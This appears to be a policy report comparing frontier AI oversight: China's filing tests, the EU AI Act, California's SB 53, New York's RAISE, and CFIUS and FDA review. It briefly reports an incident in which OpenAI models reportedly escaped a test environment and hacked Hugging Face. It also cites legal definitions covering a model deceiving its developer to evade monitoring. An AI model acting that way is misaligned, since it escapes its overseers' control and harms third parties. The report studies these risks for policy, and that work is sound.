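An answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight are violations of socialist core values, including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. The rest cover commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The question bank must have at least 50 questions on each of the 17 risks in the first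 two groups and 20 on each of the others. The developer must update it every month.

The 90% pass rate applies to the model's answers before filtering. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass. The developer relies on filters, including a library of at least 10,000 keywords updated weekly, to catch such answers in the public service.

A developer cannot pass by training its model to refuse political questions. The questions a model should answer must include some on China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", and the model may refuse no more than 15 in a sample of 300. It has to discuss these subjects within the limits on content, which is harder to train than a refusal.

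### Hacking, biological weapons and loss of control

None of the 31 risks concerns a model's ability to hack, to help someone make a biological weapon or to escape human control. Officials could object to particular answers on these subjects on grounds of national security or illegal content, but the standard does not require anyone to measure the underlying capability. A developer could therefore file in China without measuring the skill that led the US government to act against Fable 5. The standard's several cybersecurity rules, such as checks for hidden backdoors and defences against malicious prompts, protect the model from attackers.

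The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers have warned about. Safety frameworks from 2024 and 2025 discuss loss of control, and officials are now turning the frameworks' principles into rules for AI agents, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026). But these frameworks have not added a loss-of-control test to the filing standard.

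China may introduce a new official test. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a safety benchmark for large models, which covers subjects including data leaks and hallucinations. In November, officials were preparing broader safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of reports by Bloomberg and others, found no date for these standards.

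For now, checks on the most dangerous capabilities depend largely on the companies. Ma (2026) reported in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* that DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk around the start of December 2026. The policy sets stricter safety requirements for releasing its most advanced models. Few developers publish what they find. Antipov (2026), in *Дешевле, злее и без соплей*, an article on Chinese models, gives a count of nine public risk assessments before launch among 857 releases. Some of the other developers may have run tests without publishing the results.

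The 2026 changes to the filing system extended it to new kinds of product. 植德律师事務所's *人工智能月刊* (2026) reports that in July the CAC announced the first seven filings for AI services that run on the phone itself, and separate measures on AI services that imitate human companions took effect. One of these companion services completed its filing in September or October. China also amended its Cybersecurity Law to add provisions on AI from 1 January 2026, as 植德律师事務所's *人工智能月刊* (2025) noted.

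### How many services, and how long they wait

By 31 October 2026 the CAC had completed 1,245 filings, and its local offices had registered 955 applications. The totals at the end of 2025 were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The CAC therefore completed 497 filings in ten months, compared with 446 in all of 2025.

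Registrations grew even faster. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) records that local offices added 46 in January and February. They added 224 in September and October. Enforcement probably explains part of the increase. In April the CAC began a campaign against abuses of AI, and missing filings and registrations were among its first targets. 朱 and 吕 report that in the first phase officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products. Some had broken other rules, but 14,000 is more than six times the total number of filings and registrations, so many AI products had probably reached the public without either.

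The best figure for waiting times comes from Beijing, where officials said in February 2026 that they had cut the average filing time to two months (GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026)). That is somewhat longer than the US review of GPT-5.6, even counting the time officials had with the model before its limited launch. The average does not show how long the slowest cases took, and it may leave out companies that gave up. The CAC's notices cover only completed filings, so outsiders cannot calculate how often officials refuse.

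### Where companies still negotiate

Officials and applicants still have much to settle between them despite the published numbers. Under the standard, developers must set their own criteria for recognising each of the 31 risks. People may judge "harming the national image" differently, so a model that scores 93% by the company's criteria may score lower by an official's. When officials then ask for more material, the company has to work out what would satisfy them.

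Beijing's local office gives applicants "one-on-one" guidance, which officials credit with shortening the wait. This guidance helps companies that would otherwise have to guess what officials want. It also means that officials explain part of the working standard to applicants in private, and companies in other provinces may not get the same help.

Local offices also differ in how many registrations they announce. Beijing announced 106 new registrations in a single batch in November 2026. Guangdong, where Tencent and Huawei are headquartered, had registered 108 in total by 20 October, according to 每日经济新闻's *广东省新增7款已完成登记的生成式人工智能服务* (2026). The gap may come from the number of applicants, the speed of the offices or how strictly each one enforces the duty to register, but these figures are not enough to tell which.

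Companies also have to ask officials whether a modified model needs a new filing. Writing prompts for a filed model or connecting it to a company's documents normally doesn't require one. Substantial retraining may turn it into a new model, but 朱 and 吕 found no public rule on how much retraining requires a new filing. They advise companies to consider whether the weights have changed, whether the model can do materially different things, and who controls it and is responsible for its output. A company that judges this wrongly may end up offering an unfiled service.

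The developers Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft the standard, alongside universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Their own models have to meet it, as do those of smaller competitors that had no part in the drafting.

This bargaining is narrower than the summer 2026 negotiations between Anthropic and the U.S. Commerce Department, which had no shared list of risks or pass rate to refer to. A Chinese applicant may argue with officials about whether an answer is acceptable or a document is sufficient, but both sides use the same list and pass rate.

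### A predictable route to a political test

The Chinese system has advantages for a company deciding whether to build an AI product. The company can learn from public documents whether it probably needs a filing or a registration, which office to approach and what scores to aim for, and it can run most of the test itself before contacting anyone. More than a thousand services have completed the process. A small company can also build on a filed model and use the lighter track, without negotiating with a minister or sending engineers to the capital.

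The objection to the test is that it enforces political censorship. Article 4 of the Measures requires AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values", and the standard applies this requirement through keywords, test questions and pass rates. *Translation Snapshot*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that China's standards for generative AI reflect the leadership's concern about content "that the Communist Party finds objectionable". The standard also has rules on privacy, discrimination and consent to the use of personal data, similar to those in many democracies. But political content gets some of the heaviest testing, and a developer cannot lawfully offer a service to the Chinese public without accepting the political limits. Publishing the rules makes this censorship predictable, and possibly more thorough, since every developer can train its model to comply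 before officials see it.

The Measures give a provider no procedure for contesting a refused filing, though Article 18 lets users complain to the authorities about a service. A company that thinks officials have misjudged its model would have to use general administrative law to challenge the same regulator that supervises the rest of its business. If it launches anyway, Article 21 lets officials order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A statute could add deadlines and a right of appeal, and China's state planning agency spoke in July 2026 of speeding up work on an AI law.

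The process may also do little to make models safer. The police inspected filed and registered models and services in 2026 and found that most operators still focused on making "the model say fewer wrong things" and lacked verifiable controls over what happened to outputs and data. The ministry also complained that companies had bought security equipment and never used it, and warned that filing is "not proof of safety". One would expect these findings when the test concentrates on what models say, because companies prepare for what is tested.

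CSET doubts that companies racing to release new models will follow the standards closely. It also reports that China's standards body has become less transparent and often delays publication. For example, the authorities issued the 2025 standard on 25 April but did not put it online until 30 June, which left developers four months to prepare before it took effect.

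## The European Union and California: published duties without prior approval

Like China, the European Union and California publish their rules, but a developer can release a frontier model in either place without official approval. The developer must give the authorities certain information, assess the model's risks and document how it manages them. Officials can act later if it breaks the rules. Both laws therefore belong in the same cell of the grid as President Biden's reporting order of 2023. President Trump revoked that order, but legislatures passed these laws, so no executive can revoke them alone.

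### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU AI Act of 2024 has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The strictest duties in that chapter apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", the Act's closest equivalent to frontier models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities and can spread through the products that other companies build on it. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or its effects on health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society.

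Under *Article 51*, a model falls into this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission, the EU's executive, decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold case by case, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* notes.

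The threshold is a tenth of the one in Biden's order, so it covers many more models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, cites May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which listed about fifteen models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations and only three above 10^26.

Under *Article 52* of the Act (European Commission online text), a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan large training runs in advance, so they may have to give notice well before release. In the notice, a developer can argue that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risk despite the computing power used to train it. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model is covered. A developer whose model the Commission has designated on its own initiative can ask for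 a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

These procedures determine which duties apply to a model. They do not decide whether the developer may release it, and Article 52 does not require the developer to wait for an answer before releasing it.

The Act is less clear about the period before release. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. This is hard to reconcile with a duty to give notice during training, but the Commission maintains that developers must notify it once they know they are developing such a model.

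The Act defines placing a model on the market as first making it available in the EU in the course of business. A model probably hasn't been placed on the market if its developer uses it only inside its own laboratory in California, or if US officials have confined it to US organisations, as they did with Mythos 5 in late June. The EU's release duties may therefore not yet apply when US officials are choosing who can use a model.

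### What a developer owes before release

According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, all developers of general-purpose models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and intrusion. They may do the evaluation themselves.

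The risks include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

The four duties are broadly worded, so the details are in a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a developer signs it. *Article 55* requires a developer that follows neither the Code nor a European standard to show the Commission another adequate way of complying, so signing is the easier route for most companies.

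Under the Code's safety and security chapter, a signatory adopts a general safety framework and then writes a *Model Report* for each covered model. The report describes the model, the risks the company identified, the tests it ran and the safeguards it added. It also explains the company's decision to go ahead, including why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what would undermine that judgment.

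The signatory must give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places the model on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, provided it promptly sends an interim version. Customers may therefore be using the model before officials receive the full report.

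The Code also requires signatories to get outside evaluation unless their model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they cannot find suitable evaluators. CSIS reports that the industry attacked even this version as going beyond the Act.

### What the Commission can enforce since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Shortly before that year ended, a regulation amending the Act, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

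The Omnibus delayed a different part of the Act, the rules for high-risk AI systems, to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to a copy of the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. While legislators were still negotiating, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that this delay would not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models. The European Commission's announcement on Futurium (2026) confirmed on 3 August that enforcement had begun the day before.

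CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office gained exclusive responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A developer that sells a chatbot based on its own model therefore has one supervisor for both the chatbot and the model.

To see how these powers work, suppose researchers found a jailbreak in a covered model, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5, and reported it to the AI Office.

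The office could begin by asking the developer for its documentation and test results. In the European Commission's text, *Article 91* requires a request to state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline and the fines for false or incomplete answers.

If that information is not enough to establish whether the developer is complying, the office can test the model itself. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts. *Article 92*, published by the European Commission, requires the office to consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states, before an evaluation. The office can appoint outside experts and request access to the model through an API or to its source code, again giving reasons in writing.

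Under *Article 93*, in the same European Commission text, the Commission can request safeguards if the evaluation raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that a developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. An evaluation is a condition only for requesting safeguards. Withdrawal, though harsher, need only be "necessary and appropriate".

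A developer that ignores a request risks a fine. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum for intentional or negligent breaches at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls these powers "significant".

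Article 93 also allows negotiation. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by formal decision and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Lutnick settled with Anthropic in much the same way in June, but without defining the commitments. EU law specifies who may accept such an offer, what it must address and how it becomes binding.

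### Informal dialogue comes first

Since August 2025, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers about how they assess and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues the "first tool of choice" and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue is not enough. Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. The Commission expected to continue the dialogues after 2 August and perhaps intensify them.

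Like the American talks over GPT-5.6, the dialogues are private, so outsiders cannot see what officials asked for or what companies changed in response. But the AI Office and the developer are discussing published duties, and the developer does not need the office's agreement to launch. A company that finds a request unreasonable can release its model and wait to see whether the Commission will put the request in a formal document with reasons.

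Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, the most disputed releases of 2026, both came out before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The Commission could still use those powers later while the models remained on the EU market. Its August announcement mentions recent public concern about European cybersecurity and about AI acting outside human control, but names no model or developer under investigation. There is no public example yet of the Commission formally restricting a frontier model, and so no evidence of how quickly it could.

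The office may also have too few people. Lawfare cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission has added other sources of information, including a tool for employees to report violations securely and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. These could help a small office find problems, but it would still need people to investigate them.

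### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is a narrower law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* (2025) lists a mandatory shutdown capability among the provisions of SB 1047 that Wiener left out of SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a broader shift in state bills from liability towards transparency after the veto.

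The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its heaviest duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The table compares the law with the EU rules, using the statute as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and CSIS's account of the Code.

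| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computing threshold** | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | 10^26 operations |
| **Notice before release** | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will | None |
| **Document due at release** | Model Report to the AI Office | Transparency report on the company's website |
| **Deadlines for reporting incidents** | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
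| **Can officials demand access to test the model?** | Yes | No |
| **Can officials have a model withdrawn?** | Yes | No |
| **Highest penalty** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

A large developer must write, publish and comply with a *frontier AI framework*. The framework describes, among other things, how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators and how it secures the model weights. "Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

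A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model. Every covered developer must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. It can put all this in the system card it would probably have published anyway.

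Giving a model to someone mainly for evaluation does not count as deployment, so a developer can send an early version to CAISI without publishing anything. Letting customers use a model in a limited preview normally counts as deployment, which means the public should learn about its risks while access is still restricted.

SB 53 also covers models that only the developer can use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The US framework has no comparable requirement, as far as is known. The public cannot read these summaries because the law exempts them, like incident reports, from public records requests.

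A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document or submit a required incident report, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although some of the duties apply to them too.

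### The first year

In July, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This was the most serious known incident of the year, but the state said it did not meet SB 53's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Wiener told Pho that Newsom should have chosen the original bill.

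Under California's statute, loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer therefore may not have to report that its model broke into another company's systems if nobody is hurt and the damage stays below the catastrophic level. The EU Code, by contrast, requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

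In the Carnegie Endowment study *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Ziosi and colleagues judge SB 53 mainly as a way of gathering evidence. They write that governments may lock in the wrong rules if they write detailed ones too early, but leave the public exposed to serious risks if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design and disclose their own safety practices, and officials check what the companies report. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "critical first step" and say California still needs to develop its capacity for evaluating models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

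That assessment is favourable, but according to the study, officials still have to decide which companies the law should cover, how much detail a framework needs and how to sort incident reports. The first public summaries of incidents are not due until January 2027. Some of the study's contributors now work for organisations with a stake in the law, including one at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

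The coverage problem may be the most urgent. The only models above 10^26 operations on Epoch's list are xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch's figures are estimates, and developers know their own totals better. But if the estimates are roughly right, a company could train one of the most capable models in the world and have no duties for it under SB 53. The Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but only the legislature can adopt it, whereas the European Commission can itself designate a model.

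### New York and the federal attempt to override state laws

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE, was originally stronger than California's SB 53. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Developers would have judged the risk first, but the state could have sued them if they judged it wrongly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the text close to SB 53. CSIS reports that legislators had already dropped mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours compared with California's 15 days. The law takes effect in 2027, according to Fox News.

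The Trump administration wants a single federal standard that would displace such laws. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation but dropped it. That December, Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House recommended a light federal law that would override existing and future state bills. These steps put pressure on the states, but an executive order cannot displace a state law without an act of Congress or a court ruling. California was still preparing to extend SB 53 in November.

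SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California may accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting standard in place of its own. More unusually, the law also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A confidentiality clause in a federal testing agreement might therefore keep a developer from publishing test results that SB 53 would otherwise require it to summarise. No one appears to have tested this in court, and some of the testing agreements may not be contracts.

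### Can developers judge their own models?

The main objection to disclosure laws is that the developer still judges its own model. It chooses the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the remaining danger is acceptable. CSIS reports that Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher who chaired one of the EU Code's working groups, argued during the drafting that companies should not "grade their own homework".

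Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) goes further and calls for a federal law requiring developers to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. SB 53 imposes no such duty. A company could find that its model was dangerous, publish that finding accurately and release the model anyway. It would break the law only if its own framework had ruled out such a release.

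Defenders of disclosure reply that the public promises in a framework are enforceable. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because it holds developers to their safety commitments and because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Such promises used to be voluntary, but California can now seek a penalty if a company skips an outside test that its framework requires before every release.

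The record of voluntary promises shows why enforcement might help. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Project Midas graded companies on safety commitments made at the 2024 Seoul summit, giving Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. Both are advocacy groups applying their own criteria, but neither result suggests that publicity alone was enough to make companies keep their promises.

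Enforcement depends on what the company promised, though. SB 53 lists the subjects a framework must cover but does not set a minimum for any of them. A breach is much harder to prove when a developer has committed to "appropriate" testing than when it has named the test and the score, so developers may have an incentive to be vague. A developer can also change its promises and has 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it, so it could relax a rule, release a model under the new version and tell the public weeks later.

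The penalty is also small. For the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. For a company earning $20 billion, it is 0.005%, whereas the EU maximum would be $600 million. A lawsuit would also damage a company's reputation, which may worry it more than the fine. But some companies might reasonably decide the penalty was worth paying if they could lose important customers to a competitor by delaying a release for a few weeks.

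Officials also have to find out when a company breaks a promise. California cannot demand access to a model, so it depends on company reports and employee disclosures. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. The new safeguards cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so they exclude an engineer on another team who notices a skipped test. That engineer can still use California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place, so "illusion" is too strong. But the general law lacks some of the new protections, such as an anonymous internal reporting channel.

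The EU has a better answer to the objection because the AI Office can test a model itself or appoint experts to do it, and the Commission can overrule a developer's judgment that a risk is acceptable. But these steps normally happen after release, which is too late to contain an open model.

Legislators can also require outside evaluation without requiring government approval. Illinois's recent SB 315 makes third-party evaluation compulsory but lets the developer decide when to release its model. This approach depends on having enough competent evaluators who are independent of the companies that pay them. Ziosi and colleagues list stronger evaluation among California's unfinished tasks.

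The enforceability of promises therefore answers only part of the objection. California can hold developers to the standards they publish but cannot make them adopt higher ones. The state government now seems to share this concern, since its Government Operations Agency recommended in November 2026 that the state, not the companies, set baseline safety standards. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) also describes proposals for independent testing throughout training and deployment, a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and limits on AI that designs its own successors. The bill Newsom vetoed in 2024 contained a version of the shutdown proposal.

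The legislature would have to turn most of these recommendations into law. California has already enacted two supporting measures, SB 813 and AB 1405, which set up a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors. Even the November proposals, as the governor's office summarises them, do not mention a general requirement for the state to approve each model before release.

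## Drug approval and foreign investment review: negotiation under statute

The European Union and California let a developer release a model without prior government approval. Under two much older US systems, the government can stop a foreign investor from buying an American company or keep a new drug off the market. Officials in both systems negotiate with one company at a time, as US officials did with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. But in these older systems, Congress has set by law who decides, on what grounds, and roughly how long they may take.

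### How CFIUS reviews a purchase

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) examines foreign acquisitions, and some smaller investments, for risks to national security. The Treasury chairs it, and eight other departments and White House offices are permanent members. An executive order created it in 1975, but its powers now come from section 721 of the Defense Production Act. President Biden used the same act for his 2023 order on AI reporting.

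Companies must notify CFIUS of some deals that involve critical technologies or a foreign government, but most filings are voluntary. Many companies file by choice because CFIUS will not normally reopen a deal it has cleared unless the companies misled officials or broke an agreement. If they never file, CFIUS can call in the deal for review at any time, as HSF Kramer's *Observations on the 2025 CFIUS Annual Report* (2026) points out.

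Executive Order 14409 also makes review voluntary but offers developers no comparable protection. The export order applied to Fable 5 despite the model's reported approval.

After accepting a full notice, CFIUS has 45 days to review the deal. It can then open an investigation of up to 45 more days, with one 15-day extension in extraordinary circumstances. If no conditions would resolve its remaining concerns, it can refer the deal to the president, who has 15 days to decide and must announce the decision publicly. Companies with simpler deals can file a short declaration instead and get a response within 30 days.

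CFIUS's annual report for 2025 lists 347 cases (140 declarations and 207 full notices). Officials cleared 67% of them within the first 30 or 45 days, excluding days when a government shutdown paused the deadlines. They investigated 114 of the notices, and the president blocked two deals. From 2016 to 2025, companies filed 2,263 notices and presidents made only nine decisions, so almost every difficult case ended in clearance, an agreement or a withdrawal.

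Reviews can take longer than the statutory time limits suggest. With the committee's approval, companies can withdraw a notice and refile it, which starts a new review. They withdrew 61 notices filed in 2025 and refiled 51 of them, usually because officials had identified a risk and the companies wanted more time to consider the proposed conditions. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) warns clients that refiling, government shutdowns and talks over conditions can all push a case past the statutory periods. The deadlines therefore limit how long officials can delay a company that insists on a decision, but a company that wants its deal approved will often agree to wait.

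### Mitigation agreements

A *mitigation agreement* is a binding contract in which a company accepts conditions so that the government will let a transaction proceed. CFIUS may ask for one only after its analysis of the national security risk justifies it. In 2025, it cleared 15 notices after adopting such an agreement or order. It adopted measures or conditions for 25 notices in all (12%), including some for deals that the companies then abandoned.

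These percentages understate how often CFIUS intervenes because it counts each refiling as a new notice. A single difficult deal can therefore add several notices to the total but may produce only one agreement. The law firm Clifford Chance's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) also concludes that the statistics understate the rate of mitigated and blocked deals.

CFIUS describes the required actions as specific and verifiable. A company may have to separate its computer networks from its new owner's, keep certain equipment in the United States, or let only authorised people use a sensitive system. It may have to appoint a government-approved security officer, pay for independent audits, or give officials a chance to object before it moves its data. An inspector can check whether two networks are separate much more easily than whether Anthropic is keeping its promise to Commerce Secretary Howard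 Lutnick to address security risks "proactively".

The Treasury and at least one other agency monitor each new agreement. At the end of 2025, CFIUS was monitoring 234 agreements and conditions. Officials made 40 site visits that year, interviewing staff, inspecting records and testing access controls. If a company breaks its agreement, CFIUS can fine it or reopen its review of the deal.

Enforcement has varied from year to year. Wiley Rein's *CFIUS 2024 Annual Report* says officials made 79 site visits and imposed five civil penalties in 2024. The committee's account of compliance in 2025 records two findings that companies had failed to make a mandatory filing, but no fines. The law firm Pillsbury's *CFIUS 2025 Annual Report* (2026) attributes the decline in several measures partly to the shutdowns, but adds that fewer agreements also fit the Trump administration's policy of speeding up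 investment. The statute did not change between the two years, so even under published rules, much still depends on each administration's priorities and budget.

CFIUS must also by law keep a company's information confidential, normally including the fact that the company filed. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether two similar buyers received similar conditions. But CFIUS must report to Congress every year. In the classified version of the report, it must disclose any recommendation that the president block a deal, and members of Congress can ask for a briefing. The public version omits company names but gives the number of cases, their outcomes and the median time they took.

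The White House could publish the same figures for its reviews of AI models without naming a developer or revealing a test question.

### Ralls v. CFIUS

Courts have also set a minimum standard for how CFIUS treats companies. The leading case is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014), from the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit. In March 2012 Ralls, owned by two Chinese nationals, bought four American companies that were developing wind farms in Oregon near a US Navy installation. It had not sought approval beforehand. CFIUS issued an order restricting the project, and President Obama then replaced it with one that required Ralls to sell.

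Ralls sued, arguing that the government had taken its property without due process, the fair procedure the Constitution guarantees. A lower court dismissed the case. Wakeman (2014), in *Bringing More Due Process to CFIUS*, notes that the appeal was the first time a federal court had considered how due process applied to the committee.

The government argued that Ralls had already been heard. The company had submitted written arguments, met officials, answered their questions and learned in advance what they intended to do. The D.C. Circuit held that this was not enough, because Ralls had never seen the evidence and so could not respond to it. Before the president blocks a deal, the government must tell the company about the official action, show it the unclassified evidence and let it rebut that evidence. Officials may withhold classified material, but they cannot cite national security to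 withhold the rest.

Ralls won the right to respond to the evidence, but the ruling did not entitle it to keep its wind farms. The judges did not decide whether the wind farms were dangerous, because the statute bars courts from reviewing the president's final decision. They also doubted whether a fairer procedure would have changed that decision.

It also won partly because the order affected property it already owned, valued at $6 million in the court record. An AI developer relying on the case would need to show that a restriction on release had deprived it of property, which is less obvious than when the government orders a company to sell what it has bought.

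Another part of the ruling could help a developer challenge an order that has already been lifted. The government argued that Ralls could no longer challenge the original CFIUS order because the president had revoked it. The court disagreed, because such orders usually end before judges can fully review them and Ralls might face another one. As a rule of thumb, it treated any government action that typically lasts less than two years as too short to litigate fully. The export order on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, and Lutnick reserved the power to restore it.

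### How the FDA approves a drug

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) starts from a stricter rule than CFIUS. A company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the agency approves it. The company has to show that the drug is safe for its intended use and provide "substantial evidence", from adequate and well-controlled studies, that it works. After an initial 60-day check, the agency aims to decide on most applications for wholly new drugs within ten months, or six for priority cases.

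The FDA negotiates these targets with the drug industry every five years, along with the fees that companies pay for reviews. It publishes the resulting agreement, and Congress then renews the law that authorizes the fees. The agency also publishes its scientists' reviews of the drugs it approves, with trade secrets removed. For hard cases, it can convene an advisory committee of outside experts, who normally discuss the evidence in public. The committee's vote does not bind the agency, but the public can see when officials go against it.

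Companies and officials still bargain over many things, including the design of trials, the wording of the label and the studies that must follow approval. The FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, which tracks these follow-up studies, distinguishes those that a statute or regulation requires from those that a company merely agrees to in writing.

Some approvals depend heavily on this later work. Under *accelerated approval*, the FDA can accept an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. The table shows how many follow-up studies were off their original schedule as of 30 September 2024. The FDA counts a study as off schedule if it is late or if the company ended it early without submitting a final report.

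| Purpose of the study | Open studies | Off schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the benefit after accelerated approval | 113 | 19 (17%) |
| Test the drug in children | 620 | 252 (41%) |
| Investigate a serious safety risk | 885 | 218 (25%) |
| Confirm a drug approved on animal evidence | 18 | 0 |
| **All required studies** | **1,636** | **489 (30%)** |
| **Studies agreed to in writing** | **386** | **79 (20%)** |

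The overall figure for required studies makes companies' progress look somewhat better than it is, because 616 of the 1,147 studies on schedule had not begun and were not yet due to begin. But it also overstates delays, since the FDA usually measures them against the original timetable even when it has accepted that a company needs more time. Older studies better show what eventually happens. Of the 316 studies the FDA required in fiscal year 2018, companies had fulfilled 35% by September 2024 and were late with 24%. The agency had released them from another 20%, for example because the study was no longer feasible.

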